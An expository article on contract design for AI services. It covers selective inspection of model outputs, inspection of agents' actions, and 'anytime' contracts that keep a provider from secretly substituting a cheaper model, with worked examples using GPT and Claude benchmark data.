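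Under the best contract, the client inspects only short answers, paying $0.47 for each one that wins and $0.03 for every long answer. The provider then uses GPT-4o, and the client earns about $1.00 per answer, 14 percent more than under the best contract without selective inspection. Only 11 percent of GPT-4o's answers are short, so inspection costs an average of about $0.03 per answer.

This contract rewards two results instead of one because the data don't meet the theorem's conditions. The cheaper model, GPT-4o Mini, writes long answers slightly more often than GPT-4o. The provider also collects a large rent, since it receives about 5 cents per answer, roughly ten times what GPT-4o costs it.

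The 14 percent gain is uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the prompts, selective inspection was strictly better in about 90 percent of the samples, and in those its advantage ranged from 1.5 to 21 percent. Selective inspection remained useful when they raised or lowered the cost of inspection by up to a factor of five. But they assumed that the provider could only choose between models. If the provider could also make its answers longer, it could collect the 3 cents without facing an inspection.

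Saig and colleagues' other dataset covers 500 software bugs and six OpenAI models. The principal starts with two tests and can then run eight more. She wants the provider to use GPT-5, which fixes 65 percent of the bugs, although GPT-5 mini fixes 60 percent at about an eighth of the cost. She should run the extra tests after two successes if they are cheap, after two failures if they cost more, and not at all if they cost more still. The switch to failures probably happens because GPT-5 fails both initial tests only 12 percent of the time but passes both 42 percent of the time, so she pays for fewer inspections. When the researchers added correlation between the tests, inspecting after only one of the possible initial results was still best, even though their theorem no longer applied.

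### Inspecting the action itself

A principal may also be able to pay to inspect what the agent did, rather than to measure the outcome more accurately. In 2024, Alireza Fallah and Michael Jordan studied random inspections of agents who might skip a costly safety step. They assume linear contracts, so their results don't show that linear pay is best. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2026), by Tomer Ezra, Stefano Leonardi and Matteo Russo, also studies schemes in which the principal can inspect actions.

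When safety inspections are expensive, a principal using linear pay has a reason to pay more and inspect less. Suppose a contractor's share of revenue is worth 20 to him on average, and he can save 3 by skipping a safety step that doesn't affect revenue. If he loses his pay when an inspector finds that he skipped the step, inspecting 15 percent of jobs is enough to deter him. If his share were worth 30, inspecting 10 percent would be enough.

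Inspecting actions can also make random checks worthwhile where rechecking results doesn't. In the pass-or-fail example, suppose the principal can pay 8 to learn whether the agent worked. She pays the same bonus for every pass, unless she checks and finds that he shirked. If she checks a share r of the passes, the bonus has to be:

12 / (0.48 + 0.26r).

The first checks reduce the bonus the most, so she should check only about 56 percent of passes. Her total cost, including inspections, is then 17.5, compared with 17.9 if she checked every pass and 18.5 if she checked none.

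### When the client can leave at any time

The principal may inspect for as long as a contract lasts, and may end it based on what she sees. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that a linear contract can then fail even if every reading correctly records success or failure.

Suppose a client pays a fixed amount for each task an AI provider completes successfully, and leaves after the first success. The provider gets exactly one payment whichever model it uses, so it will choose the model with the lowest expected cost per success. In the leaderboard data that Velasevic and colleagues use, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds on 61 percent of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50 percent, but Opus costs about 3.4 times as much per attempt. Opus needs 1.6 attempts on average, which cost as much as 5.5 attempts by Sonnet, while Sonnet needs 2. The provider will therefore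 use Sonnet however large the payment is.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for linear pay doesn't cover this situation, because in their model the length of the relationship doesn't depend on the results.

A bonus for a perfect record also doesn't work. It is the cheapest contract on average when both sides know how many tasks there will be. But if the client leaves after the first failure, the contract always ends with a failure on the record, so the provider never gets the bonus.

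Velasevic and colleagues find the contract with the smallest maximum payment among those that make the provider choose the better model it promised, whatever rule the client uses for leaving. When the client leaves, the contract pays a fixed sum if the whole record is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. For these two models, each success multiplies the ratio of the cheaper model's likelihood to the promised model's by 0.5/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.39, or 1.28. The ratio is at most 1, and the provider gets paid, if at least about 56 percent of the tasks succeeded.

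If the client always left after one task, the fixed sum would have to equal the difference in the models' costs divided by the difference in their success rates, 0.11. Dividing by 0.11 is the same kind of correction as dividing by t − f. If she might use other rules, the sum has to be large enough to deter cheating under the rule that gives the provider the most reason to cheat.

An honest provider can easily miss this payment. If the client leaves after one task, Opus fails to earn it 39 percent of the time. The client can pay honest providers more often by tolerating a higher ratio. If she sets the limit at 20 instead of 1, for example, an honest provider has at most a 5 percent chance of missing the payment, whatever rule she uses. But a more lenient test also makes cheating safer, so the fixed sum has to rise.

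The client may not know how often either model succeeds. She can then hold the provider to a promised average quality s₀ by keeping a running score that starts at 1. After each task with a measured quality of s, she multiplies the score by:

1 + λ(s₀ − s).

The score rises after poor results and falls after good ones. She sets λ, which controls the size of these changes, before seeing each result. She pays if the score is below a limit when she leaves. If she promises to pay whenever the score is at most 20, the chance that a provider that keeps its promise goes unpaid is again at most 5 percent. With s₀ = 0.61 and λ = 0.46, the score for these two models equals the likelihood ratio.

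The theory covers a provider with only two choices. In a test on the leaderboard data, a contract designed to make the provider use Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet also deterred it from using any of the other Claude models listed. But Velasevic and colleagues found that a contract can deter one alternative and still leave the provider with a reason to use another that is both less accurate and more expensive.
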